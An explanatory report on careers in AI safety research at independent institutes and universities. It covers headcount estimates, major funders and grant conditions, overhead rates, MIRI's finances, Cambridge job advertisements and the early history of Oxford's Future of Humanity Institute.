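# Research careers in AI safety at independent institutes and universities: funding, hiring and visas

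## Which institutions employ alignment researchers outside the AI companies?

Alignment research aims to keep an AI system's actions consistent with human goals, values and intentions (Singh, 2026, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*). People in the field also use the term for technical AI safety research in general, and this section uses that wider sense because the same employers hire for all of it. Some researchers study how the parts of a trained model produce an answer (interpretability). Others test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network (evaluations), or design safeguards meant to hold even if the model is working against its operators (AI control). A smaller group works on the mathematics and philosophy of idealised reasoning agents (agent foundations), which requires little equipment.

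Many alignment researchers work for the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Outside these companies, the main employers are independent institutes, which rely on donations and grants, and university centres. A few government bodies also hire alignment researchers, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Institutes and universities differ in who pays for the job, how long hiring takes, what qualifications they ask for and which visas are open to foreigners.

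### Telling the two kinds apart

An independent institute is a research organisation with its own legal identity, usually a charity. It employs its own staff and answers to its own board. A university centre is a research group inside a university, which employs the centre's staff under university rules.

Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, employs its own researchers. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), also in Berkeley, has its own director and website but is not a legal entity, so the University of California employs its researchers.

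An institute's director spends its money within a budget that the board approves. When a university centre wins a grant, the money goes to the university, which makes one person, the principal investigator, answerable for it. The principal investigator is usually a member of the faculty and decides what research to spend the grant on, but must follow the university's rules on pay, purchasing and travel.

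An independent institute's director can make an offer as soon as the people running the search agree on a candidate. A principal investigator at a university can choose a candidate, but the university still has to create the post, assign it a pay grade and check that the search followed its procedures.

An independent institute's board can dissolve it. Donors can't, but if they stop giving, the effect is much the same after a year or two. A university can close a centre even when donors are willing to fund it, and Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2024.

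An organization's name is a poor guide to whether it is a university institute, an independent charity or a company. FHI had "institute" in its title but belonged to a university, while the Center for AI Safety sounds like part of a university but is a separate charity. When journalists write about "independent" laboratories, they often mean new companies. Singh reports that The Economist counted 29 such "neolabs", founded over two years, which raised a combined $23 billion. Some, like Safe Superintelligence Inc, name safety as their main purpose, but they have investors rather than donors, so this section groups them with the companies.

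A new project that is not yet a charity may work through a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives the project's money and employs its staff. The project's founders choose whom to hire and what each person works on, but the employment contract is with the sponsor.

### How each kind arose

The oldest organisation in the field is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. University centres followed. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opened at Oxford in 2005, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in 2016, under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. For about two decades, people who wanted to do this work outside a company had few options beyond MIRI and these few university centres.

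Several American non-profits employ alignment researchers. Redwood Research, which works on AI control, dates from 2021. The Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI (originally the Fund for Alignment Research) followed in 2022, and METR, which measures what AI systems can do, in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in Montréal in June 2025, with Mila, the Quebec AI institute, as its operating partner.

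Independent institutes tend to be newer than university groups. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists organisations and their founding years as of September 2025. About 33 of the active entries are independent institutes (one is a single researcher working alone), and 30 of those date from 2021 or later. Half of the 16 university groups were founded before 2021. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference a little, since small institutes that folded before the list was compiled may be missing from it. Still, most of the institutes now hiring have existed for about five years or less, so a candidate cannot check where their researchers ended up fifteen years after joining.

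McAleese does not include MIRI among the 33. He treats its technical research as having ended in 2024, by which time it had turned mainly to policy and public communication. He lists five of its people under advocacy.

### Two career ladders

University research careers follow a fixed order. A doctoral student works under a professor, typically for about five years in the United States and three or four in Britain, usually funded by a scholarship or the professor's grants. Next comes a postdoc, a fixed-term research job of one to three years, and many people do more than one. A researcher may then become a research fellow, especially in Britain, with more freedom to choose topics but often still on a fixed-term contract. The last step is a faculty post, which can lead to permanent employment. At that point a researcher can normally become a principal investigator, take on doctoral students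 and start a group. Before then, researchers mostly work on somebody else's grant.

Institutes have fewer career levels, and no outside body standardises them, so titles vary from one institute to the next. The usual entry point is a fellowship, which involves a few months of research under a mentor, often at a separate training organisation such as MATS. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes such fellowships as offering training and networking to people who want a career in the field. They generally provide a stipend or cover participants' costs. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) tracks the programmes open to people outside the usual academic and company pipelines. Most run once or twice a year with short application windows, so an applicant who finds them all closed in October has probably just missed the winter intake.

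Research engineers and research scientists rank above fellows. Engineers build and run the experiments, while scientists decide which experiments are worth running and write up the results. In an organisation of eight people, one person may well do both jobs. A team lead sets the direction for several researchers and helps choose new ones. 80,000 Hours also lists managing technical researchers, and keeping them focused and productive, as a line of work within fieldbuilding, its term for jobs that help the field grow. Someone with the right experience can join an institute at any level, whereas a university will rarely appoint a postdoc who has not finished a doctorate.

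The title "fellow" confuses newcomers because it covers positions that can look alike on a CV but are years apart in experience. A "research fellow" at a British university is a paid researcher who usually has a doctorate and some years of work after it, while a "fellow" at MATS is a trainee.

### How many people there are, and where they work

The most recent count of the whole field appears to be McAleese's. In September 2025 he put technical AI safety at 604 full-time equivalents (two half-time researchers count as one), up from his estimate of about 300 in 2022. He counted about 500 more people in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy.

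McAleese did not divide the 604 by type of employer, but he published a figure for every organisation, so anyone can do the sorting. It comes out like this:

| Type of employer | Full-time equivalents | Share | Largest entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent institutes | 259 | 43% | METR 31, Apart Research 30, MATS 20 |
| Companies | 163 | 27% | Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, Goodfire 29 |
| University groups | 131 | 22% | Stanford Center for AI Safety 20, David Krueger's group 15, David Bau's group 12 |
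| Government bodies | 51 | 8% | AISI 50 |

On these figures, nearly three quarters of the field works outside the companies, and institutes employ about twice as many people as universities do. Both statements should be read with some caution because of how McAleese arrived at the numbers.

McAleese used Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, to find organisations, then checked each one's website, team page, LinkedIn and published research himself. He told a reader that the final figure for each was "an intuitive guess based on this information". An earlier version of the post gave a total of 620 and listed Apart Research twice, at 10 and at 40, until a reader noticed. The reader also asked whether the larger number included volunteers at Apart's hackathons, but McAleese's reply did not make this clear.

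The estimates for past years are even less reliable. McAleese assumes that every organisation has had its present size since it opened, so his model has 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. One reader recalled at most 30 people in the whole field in 2015, whereas the model has roughly 50, and McAleese agreed that his number was too high. He derives a growth rate of 21% a year from these estimates, so if the early ones are too high, real growth has been faster.

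The 2025 total is more likely to be too low than too high, and it probably undercounts university researchers most. A commenter who does technical safety research in academia objected that McAleese had measured "the number of people working at AI safety organizations" rather than the number working on AI safety. The count leaves out a professor's student who spends three years on interpretability in a group that has never called itself a safety group. McAleese accepted the point. Another reader noticed that each revision had also raised the figures for earlier years, and estimated that the true number might be 50 to 100% higher than the present total, or between 900 and 1,200. McAleese replied that part of the upward revision came from his change of model, so the correction may be smaller.

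Some estimates are much larger. *What do I mean by AI Safety?*, a personal web page, quotes an 80,000 Hours estimate that "a few thousand people" focus on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). That estimate isn't limited to technical research, so it is better compared with McAleese's combined total of about 1,100, which is still smaller.

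The company figures are the most open to dispute. McAleese counted only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability, and found 85 people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together. Six months later, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson reported a much higher count in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). The companies declined to give her their numbers, so she turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London. It searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and found 373 safety staff at those three companies and xAI, 119 of them at Anthropic, according to the version of the column that Mint published as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*. Its count included temporary fellows and even people who had joined in bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws). Three of the four companies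 still called the estimates too low, but none of them provided an alternative figure.

Replacing McAleese's 85 with Olson's 373 raises the companies' total to 451 and cuts the share of the field outside them from 73% to 49%. The two counts use different definitions, so the 49% figure is only a rough bound. Together, the counts support only the weaker claim that somewhere between half and three quarters of the technical researchers counted so far work outside the companies, before any correction for the academics McAleese missed.

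The institutes' lead over the universities is also less certain than it looks. Their total of 259 includes 20 people at MATS, 18 at Constellation and 10 at the London Initiative for AI Safety, and much of the work of those three is training researchers or giving them somewhere to work. Without them the institutes have 211 people, still well ahead of the universities' 131, but a moderate undercount of academics would close the gap.

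McAleese's table is better evidence on the size of a typical employer, because small errors in the counts hardly matter there. Six institutes (METR, Apart, MATS, Apollo Research, Constellation and FAR.AI) account for just over half of all institute staff, and the median institute has five people. LawZero, which McAleese put at 10, had grown to about 30 by February 2026, but few others have had as much money. University groups are also small, averaging about eight people. Thirteen of the 16 are one professor's group rather than a centre with several faculty members like CHAI. Most people in this field therefore work for either a very small charity or a very large university where only a handful of colleagues do the same work.

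## Who pays for the research, and what conditions come with the money?

Institutes and university groups draw on many of the same donors. The largest is Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), which is funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

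The other funders are far smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, and, since 2026, for Moskovitz. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pooled donations to make small grants, many to individuals, until it closed in August 2026. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, mostly supports academics. Public money comes through schemes such as the Alignment Project, which the UK's AISI runs with other governments, companies and charities. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly run AI Forge.

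The amounts below are the funders' own published figures where available. The rest come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest last updated on 1 November 2026 by Manifund, an online platform for donors.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Who may apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351m | over $1bn expected | Founders of new organisations; people and groups doing training, events and other fieldbuilding. It finds most other grantees itself |
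| SFF | $34m | $63m (main round) | Charities, projects with a fiscal sponsor, companies, university labs |
| LTFF | $1.2m | at least $0.7m before closing | Individuals and organisations, now through a successor fund |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | about $20m (an estimate) | Researchers, teams and institutions worldwide, when a call is open |
| Alignment Project | over £15m at launch | £27m in total so far | Research teams in many countries, at universities and non-profits |
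| AI Forge | – | about $1.5m per award | US universities |

These figures don't all cover the same things. Manifund's figure of $409 million for Coefficient's 2025 giving includes a second list of grants, which covers other catastrophic risks. The SFF also supports work outside AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, which sorted 89 of the organisations the SFF recommended, put AI's share at 86%.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) accepts applications from universities, and a large university may submit several if each comes from a separate lab. Even so, its money goes overwhelmingly to institutes. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists only three grants payable directly to a university (Cornell, Toronto and Oxford). These total $582,000, less than 2% of the round. A few university-linked projects received SFF money through a separate charity, the Berkeley Existential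 Risk Initiative. Schmidt's money is more common at universities. Ohio State's *Event Recap* mentions a $500,000 award for AI safety to three of its faculty and $92,364 to a fourth.

The LTFF's closure most affects people without an employer. EA Funds, which ran the LTFF, reports that it made more than 820 grants since 2017 totalling just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each on average. The fund made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024 but only 20 in 2025. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $1 million and expects most of its grants to be below $150,000. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, now offers career-transition grants of up to $200,000 and takes 12 days on average to decide. The SFF can't fund individuals who have no fiscal sponsor.

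### How a grant becomes a salary

An institute applying to the Survival and Flourishing Fund fills in a single form. The application goes first to about 40 "speculators", each with $400,000 to $500,000 to give away. If one of them approves a grant, the money usually arrives within a month, and the institute is guaranteed a place in the next main round. The fund's staff and advisers take six to eight months to complete that round.

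Twelve "recommenders" judged the 2025 round. For each applicant, a recommender drew up a marginal utility function, an estimate of how much good each additional dollar would do as the grant grew. For instance, the first $100,000 might save a team from closing, while the fifth $100,000 might only buy better computers. Tallinn set similar functions for the recommenders to express how much he wanted to leave to each one's judgement. Software then simulated many ways of dividing the money, and Tallinn could adjust the result before settling the final amounts.

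Nearly every grant on the 2025 list was for "general support", which means it was unrestricted. The institute's director can put the money towards any post in the budget. If a fiscal sponsor receives the grant, the general support covers only the sponsored project.

Coefficient's staff more often go looking for people to fund. A typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for an institute under Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

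At a university, the professor first budgets for the posts, computing time and travel the project needs. The university's research office checks the figures, adds overhead and submits the proposal. If the funder approves it, the department can open the posts, at salaries on the university's scale. Coefficient encourages its grantees to budget for salaries high enough to compete for talent. An institute can do that as soon as its board agrees, but a professor usually can't.

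A proposal may have to pass several groups of reviewers, as in the Alignment Project. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a first round with more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI staff assessed all of them, shortlisted 101, and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then read the full proposals and chose 60, a success rate of under 7.5%. Divided equally, £27 million would give each project £450,000, but the true average is probably lower because AISI planned a second round.

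The 60 awards were open to organisations outside universities. LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, won one for an AI system designed to be safe from the start. Another went to two economists, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who want to apply the economics of rules and incentives to the control of AI systems.

### How long the money lasts

An employer can safely promise a salary only for as long as it can count on the funding. If a professor wins a two-year grant that starts in January but takes until June to hire a postdoc, the contract can last about nineteen months, unless the funder agrees to a later end date.

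Most grants in this field last one to three years. In its 2025 call for technical research, Open Philanthropy expected projects to run for 6 to 24 months. Schmidt's main 2026 call, *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, offered grants of either up to $1 million or $1 million to $5 million or more, for one to three years. AI Forge awards last one year. Coefficient has committed more than $70 million to Redwood Research over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, has $68 million over three.

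A one-to-three-year postdoc fits these periods well. An American doctorate takes about five years, longer than any of them, so a supervisor who takes on a student with grant money is relying on a second grant or the department to fund the remaining years. Some funding is also less certain than its stated length suggests. OpenAI's *Indirect costs / overhead policy*, part of the terms for one of its grant programmes, allowed for multi-year grants paid a year at a time, after a light review of progress.

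Institutes depend on the same short grants, but one with several unrestricted grants and some savings can offer a job with no end date. The researcher still bears the risk of the money running out, though the contract doesn't show it. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), for example, reports that the institute, which studies the transition to superintelligent AI, had enough money for its basic budget until mid-December 2026. It was in the middle of a hiring round and had strong candidates, but thought it might have to hire fewer of them than it wanted.

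Late decisions have a similar effect, because a lab can't offer a job with money it may not receive. Schmidt had promised answers to two of its 2026 calls by the summer but had named no winners by 1 November.

### What a restricted grant rules out

The recipient of a restricted grant may spend it only on its stated purpose unless the funder agrees to a change, which the funder may refuse to do. An institute with $1 million for interpretability, for example, needs permission to use any leftover money to hire a policy researcher. It also needs permission to move the money to a more promising line of technical research, even if the original project has clearly failed.

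Some conditions apply to all the work a grant funds. In 2026 Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and others invited proposals on the safety of systems in which many AI agents interact. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* gives the terms, which exclude lobbying, attempts to influence legislation and political activity. This hardly matters for an engineer, but a researcher who wants to follow a technical result with advice on a bill would need other money for the advice. The Foresight Institute, which funds AI projects in San Francisco and Berlin, required grantees to open-source all the work it paid for, which would be awkward for someone studying a dangerous capability.

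About $9.7 million of the SFF's $34.3 million in 2025 was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. The recipient may spend the money freely but has to raise an equal amount from other donors, or sometimes more or less.

Funders can withdraw even general support after announcing it. In October 2026 the SFF publicly withdrew its recommendation of a grant to John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, over public statements it found objectionable and contrary to its values. He had already received an earlier, smaller grant, but the funders said they would not pay the rest.

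### Overhead on both sides

A university's overhead charge pays for buildings, accountants, libraries and the office that handles the grant. The university calculates it as a percentage of the project's direct costs, meaning the salaries, computing and travel in the professor's budget. If the total grant is T and the overhead rate is r, the amount left for research is T/(1 + r). At a rate of 10%, a grant of $1,000,000 leaves about $909,000, and at 60% it leaves $625,000.

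American universities negotiate an overhead rate with the federal government for federal grants. Harvard's was 69% in early 2025. Philanthropies rarely pay anything close to that. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* sets a maximum of 10% for universities, so a grant that covers $100 of direct costs can include up to $10 of overhead. Schmidt Sciences has the same maximum. Outside AI safety, the Gates Foundation pays US universities 10% and the Ford Foundation pays 20%, according to a list kept by Carnegie Mellon University.

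Institutes also pay for rent and accounting, but these costs rarely appear as a percentage on a grant. MIRI is unusually open about them. Its end-of-year appeal (MIRI, 2025) projected a 2026 budget of $2.6 million for operations, $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research. Treating operations as overhead on the other two gives a rate of 47%.

| Recipient | Rate on direct costs | Left for the work from $1,000,000 |
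|---|---|---|
| A university under Coefficient's ceiling | 10% | $909,000 |
| MIRI, on its 2026 projection | 47% | $679,000 |
| Harvard, at its negotiated federal rate | 69% | $592,000 |

The comparison is rough. Federal rules leave some costs out of the calculation, including equipment and student tuition, so a project that buys its own servers would keep more than the last row shows. MIRI's operations budget may include costs that a professor would charge directly to a grant. MIRI is also just one institute, and it now spends more on outreach than on research.

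Still, the table shows that under a 10% ceiling, donors lose less to administration when they give to a university, not more as is commonly thought, because the university pays the difference. At Harvard's rate, $909,000 of research would carry about $627,000 of overhead, of which the donor pays only $91,000. If the negotiated rate reflects real costs, the other $536,000 comes out of tuition fees, endowment income or some other part of the university's budget. A university may reasonably decline to give such a large subsidy to a research group that brings in little else.

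Philanthropies outside the field also treat independent institutes and universities differently. The Hewlett Foundation says in *A step toward supporting the true cost of nonprofits’ work* that it will accept or discuss whatever overhead rate a US non-profit proposes, but it presumes 10% for universities. British research councils generally pay 80% of what a university calculates as a project's full cost, and the university has to find the rest.

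### MIRI: living on donations and reserves

Income from donors can be irregular, as MIRI's finances show. Soares, its director at the time, reported in *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser* (2015) that it raised $631,957 from 263 donors in the summer of 2015, its biggest fundraiser up to then. Open Philanthropy later made two-year grants of about $2.1 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, donated several million dollars' worth of its currency.

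MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, according to MIRI (2024). Spending peaked in 2020, when one year's share of a new two-year grant from Open Philanthropy equalled about half of that year's spending. It was lowest in 2022, after MIRI had scaled back its alignment research and begun to rethink its strategy. Because MIRI was spending less and had savings from large gifts, it held no fundraiser between 2019 and 2025.

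Those savings meant MIRI could stop for a year to ask whether its whole approach was mistaken. A university group on a two-year project grant can't do that, because its funder expects results from the approach it funded. MIRI also didn't need any funder's agreement to turn towards policy and public communication. But that change meant one of the few places where people could do mathematical alignment research largely stopped offering that job, and outside researchers had no say.

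MIRI aims to hold two years' spending in reserve so that it can hire people for long projects. At the end of 2024 it had just over that. It expected to spend $7.1 million in 2025 and end the year with $10 million, enough for about fifteen months at its median 2026 budget of $8 million. Its leaders didn't know how many past donors would support the new strategy. Partly because of money, they also couldn't say whether they would hire one or two people for the communications team or many more.

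MIRI's 2025 fundraiser had a target of $6 million. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and the SFF matched $1.6 million of it (MIRI, *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*, 2026). Nearly a third of the donors' money arrived on December 31, so anyone planning a January hire would have spent most of December unsure how much money there would be.

An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million, and Moskovitz gave $10 million, more than five times what the 350 donors had given together. MIRI says the new money roughly tripled its reserves and lets it hire with much more confidence.

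### When most of the money has one source

The totals in Manifund's table for 2025 add up to about $566 million, 72% of it from Coefficient. Using Coefficient's own, narrower figure for AI safety, its share is 69%. The table leaves out government schemes and private gifts, and it counts some grants twice when one fund gives through another, so the evidence supports only a rough estimate of around two thirds. Coefficient's share may fall to just over half in 2026, largely because Manifund expects about $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, though most of that is still only planned.

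An institute can depend on one funder more heavily than its list of supporters suggests. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names five principal supporters for 2025. However, Longterm Wiki (2026), a site that copies funders' grant records, lists a three-year, $28.7 million grant from Coefficient to FAR.AI in September 2025. If the site copied the record correctly and the total was only slightly above $30 million, the other four supporters supplied very little of the money.

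Being funded by both Coefficient and the SFF also offers less protection than it used to. Until 2026 the SFF's money came from Tallinn. Moskovitz, who supplies most of Coefficient's money and also gives directly to MIRI, supplied $29 million of the $63 million in the SFF's 2026 main round. The SFF's advisers make their own judgements, so a project that Coefficient rejects may still get SFF funding. But if Moskovitz lost interest in AI safety, or lost his fortune, both funders would shrink at the same time. Coefficient has been recruiting other donors, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that they contributed more than $200 million in 2025 across all the causes Coefficient supports.

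Relying on one funder shapes an institute's plans well before any crisis. A director who gets most of the budget from Coefficient has to consider what its staff will want to fund when the grant comes up for renewal, every two or three years. Lately this has pushed institutes to grow. Coefficient urges those it trusts to return with bigger plans, and Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity. Growth makes the next renewal matter more, because a group of ten can survive a bad year on gifts from a few supporters, but a group of sixty has to find another very large donor or lay people off.

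Small donors can't fill such a gap at present. Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises wealthy donors, ran a public fund, the Emerging Challenges Fund, that collected $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025. One of its criteria for a grant was whether the project would benefit from a wider range of funders. Longview is now closing the fund.

A university group is somewhat better protected if its grant ends, because the professor still has a salary and the doctoral students may be able to teach. Postdocs paid from the grant have no similar fallback.

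AI companies also fund some of the research done outside them. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, about a fifth, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also backers. AISI ran the selection, so a company's contribution doesn't mean it chose the projects. A researcher who wants to avoid company money would have to check each scheme's backers. The Astralis Foundation, which funds safety work in Europe and Asia, accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees, but it doesn't take unsolicited applications.

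### Academic fashion and the funder's taste

Supporters of donor funding argue that it frees researchers from academic fashion. Academics depend on their peers to accept papers, award grants and approve promotions, so it is safer for them to work on questions that their peers already consider worthwhile. For most of MIRI's history, few academics saw alignment that way, but the 263 people who gave to MIRI in 2015 could support its work without a journal's approval. The SFF still supports such work. Its 2025 list includes $244,000 for the Agent Foundations Field Network and $140,000 for the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, two small groups that study idealised agents.

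The SFF can also fund a proposal that only one group of its recommenders strongly supports, whereas a typical academic panel looks for proposals that most of its members like. The $1.6 million recommended for MIRI in 2025 included $1.56 million from the three recommenders on the "Freedom" track and only $46,000 from the six on the main track. Two of those six, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were MIRI's chief executive and president. The split suggests that their presence didn't win MIRI the money, but their dual roles show how small the field is.

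Critics reply that donors also have preferences, and that researchers learn to follow them. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million over five months, and an accompanying guide (Open Philanthropy, 2025) described 21 research areas. Open Philanthropy marked its favourite areas with a star and those held to a higher bar with a dagger. It asked applicants with more than one idea to avoid areas with a dagger and, ideally, choose one with a star. Coefficient's technical team also approaches researchers directly. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which describes a training placement there, lists pitching neglected work to potential grantees among the tasks.

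EA Funds, itself a philanthropic funder, makes a similar criticism. In much early funding, it says, the funder decides what should exist and then looks for someone to build it. EA Funds wants its new fund to take applications from anyone, partly to find projects nobody would have thought to request. The fund's seed grant of about $1 million allows only a small test of that approach.

Both sides have a point, but the balance between them has changed since 2015. Universities showed little interest in alignment then, so almost any donor widened the choice of topics. Now one grant-maker supplies about two thirds of the money, and its list of preferred topics probably matters more than the opinion of any single academic panel. A physicist whose proposal fails at one agency can try another with different reviewers, while someone whose alignment topic has a dagger beside it has the SFF, the Alignment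 Project and a handful of small funds left to try.

Applicants can read a funder's published preferences before spending a month on a proposal, which is one advantage those preferences have over academic fashion. Donors have less control over an institute after giving it an unrestricted grant, and they may learn less about what the money bought. When a reader of MIRI's appeal asked for a cost breakdown of research it had kept private, an employee replied in the comments that MIRI publishes some lists of its work but no exhaustive account of outputs and budget (MIRI, 2025).

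Philanthropic and government money is also changing what academics choose to study. The Alignment Project's first 60 awards went to people in mathematics, economics and cognitive science as well as computer science. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are using their funding to make the outcome of AI training easier to predict, with a method Silverstein helped develop. They can do this as university professors, without joining an institute or changing disciplines.

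## How does a university centre appoint researchers, and what happened at Oxford?

Once a professor has the money for a job, the appointment goes through broadly the same stages in Britain and the United States. The examples below come from Cambridge, where the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) have advertised several research jobs since 2025. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) is the best-documented case of a centre that grew under rules like these, fought them and closed.

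### From an approved post to a contract

The professor starts by writing a job description. The personnel office compares the duties with university-wide standards and gives the post a grade, which sets the pay range. The finance office checks that the grant can cover the salary, pension contributions and payroll taxes until the contract ends. The grade belongs to the post, whoever fills it, so a professor can't simply offer an exceptional candidate more money. The professor would have to describe a more senior job, have it graded and show that the grant can cover it.

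The department then advertises the post. The University of Cambridge's *Postdoctoral Research Associate In Digital Minds (Fixed Term)* (2026), for example, advertised a postdoc at CFI on the moral psychology of digital minds. Applications were open from 6 to 22 February, for a start in May. CSER left a later vacancy open for nearly eight weeks. Public advertising gives strangers a chance at the job, but a professor who already knows the right person has to wait, consider everyone else and risk losing that person to another employer.

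A panel reads the applications, draws up a shortlist and interviews the candidates. It normally includes the project's leader and at least one member from outside the group, partly to stop professors from giving jobs to friends. The outside member has to understand what a candidate does, which is harder when the subject is new. When the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg applied to FHI in its first year, staff of the philosophy faculty assessed him. The journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, reports that Sandberg got the job after explaining some neuroscience to them and showing that he knew web design.

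The new researcher's pay comes from a fixed scale. In 2026 Cambridge pays research assistants up to £35,608 a year and research associates, its usual grade for postdocs, between £37,694 and £46,049. The research associate range has risen only about 2% since early 2025. Some universities allow a supplement for scarce skills, but the professor has to apply for it separately.

Whether someone starts as a research assistant or a research associate depends mainly on whether they have a doctorate. In an advertisement from early 2025, the University of Cambridge required research associates to have a PhD "and/or equivalent professional experience". Anyone who had submitted a thesis but not yet received the degree would start as an assistant and be promoted once they received it. On the current scale, an assistant earns at least £2,086 a year less than an associate. People without a doctorate can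 also qualify as associates, but they have to convince a panel that their experience is equivalent. CSER was more specific in the University of Cambridge's *Research Associate (Fixed Term)* (2026), which it thought would suit someone with a PhD in a technical field.

The contract usually ends when the grant does. The University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant (Fixed Term)* (2025) advertised a job at CFI helping to build a test of how well AI agents handle real data-science tasks. The project was to last two years, but applications closed in mid-November 2025 and the contract was to end on 30 September 2026, so the new assistant could count on ten months' work at most. The University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate* (2026) offered a much longer contract at CSER, for a project on how civil servants and the public find and use research.

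| Post | Advertised | Pay | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research assistant, AI agents (CFI) | October 2025 | £33,002–£35,608 | To 30 September 2026 |
| Postdoc, digital minds (CFI) | February 2026 | £37,694–£46,049 | 2 years |
| Research assistant or associate, use of research (CSER) | April 2026 | £31,236–£35,608 or £37,694–£46,049 | To 31 July 2029 |

None of these is a technical alignment job in the strict sense, but an alignment postdoc at Cambridge would be on the same scale.

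### Who may lead a grant

Most universities reserve the role of principal investigator for people with faculty posts, such as lecturers and professors, because they need the investigator to still be there when the grant's final report is due. A postdoc whose job ends with the grant may have left by then. The role also involves managing staff and dealing with any misconduct, which universities prefer to leave to people they have already vetted for a long-term post.

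Some fellowships, however, let a researcher without a faculty post hold a grant, and some universities let senior researchers apply if their department agrees. Otherwise, a postdoc with a good idea and a willing donor has to find a professor to hold the grant. The professor may let the postdoc run the project, but is still formally in charge of the money and can overrule the postdoc on how to spend it.

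A centre can depend on its leader's appointment in the same way. If the leader leaves, the university must find another faculty member willing to take over, and there may not be one in a field where most researchers are on short contracts. One of FHI's teams had this problem in 2021.

### FHI's first years

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) within Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects, including the risk of extinction. James Martin, a technology entrepreneur, paid for the first three years through what is now the Oxford Martin School. The fullest history of the institute is Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), which he describes as his own perspective and neither unbiased nor complete.

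For the first few years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. The Martin School gave £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or less than £200,000 a year. To make up the rest, FHI took on work that others would pay for, such as a European Union project on the ethics of human enhancement. Later the reinsurance company Amlin paid it £0.9 million to study how insurers' shared risk models could fail together. Sandberg recalls that staff felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise, sometimes on topics they considered less important. They produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007.

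The same pressure affected hiring. Sandberg writes that some hires had to be people whose work would make sense to academics in general and to the appointment panel members from outside FHI. He doesn't name anyone a panel rejected, so it is hard to tell how much this narrowed the choice. FHI still hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to work on technical AI safety, when very few university researchers anywhere had such a job.

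### A large grant that FHI could not spend

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about the dangers of AI that surpasses human abilities, brought FHI far more money. FHI researchers won $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute, an American charity, in 2015, and later €2 million from the European Research Council. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 gift was then the largest in the philosophy faculty's history, and about three times what the Martin School, Amlin and private donors had together given FHI by 2016.

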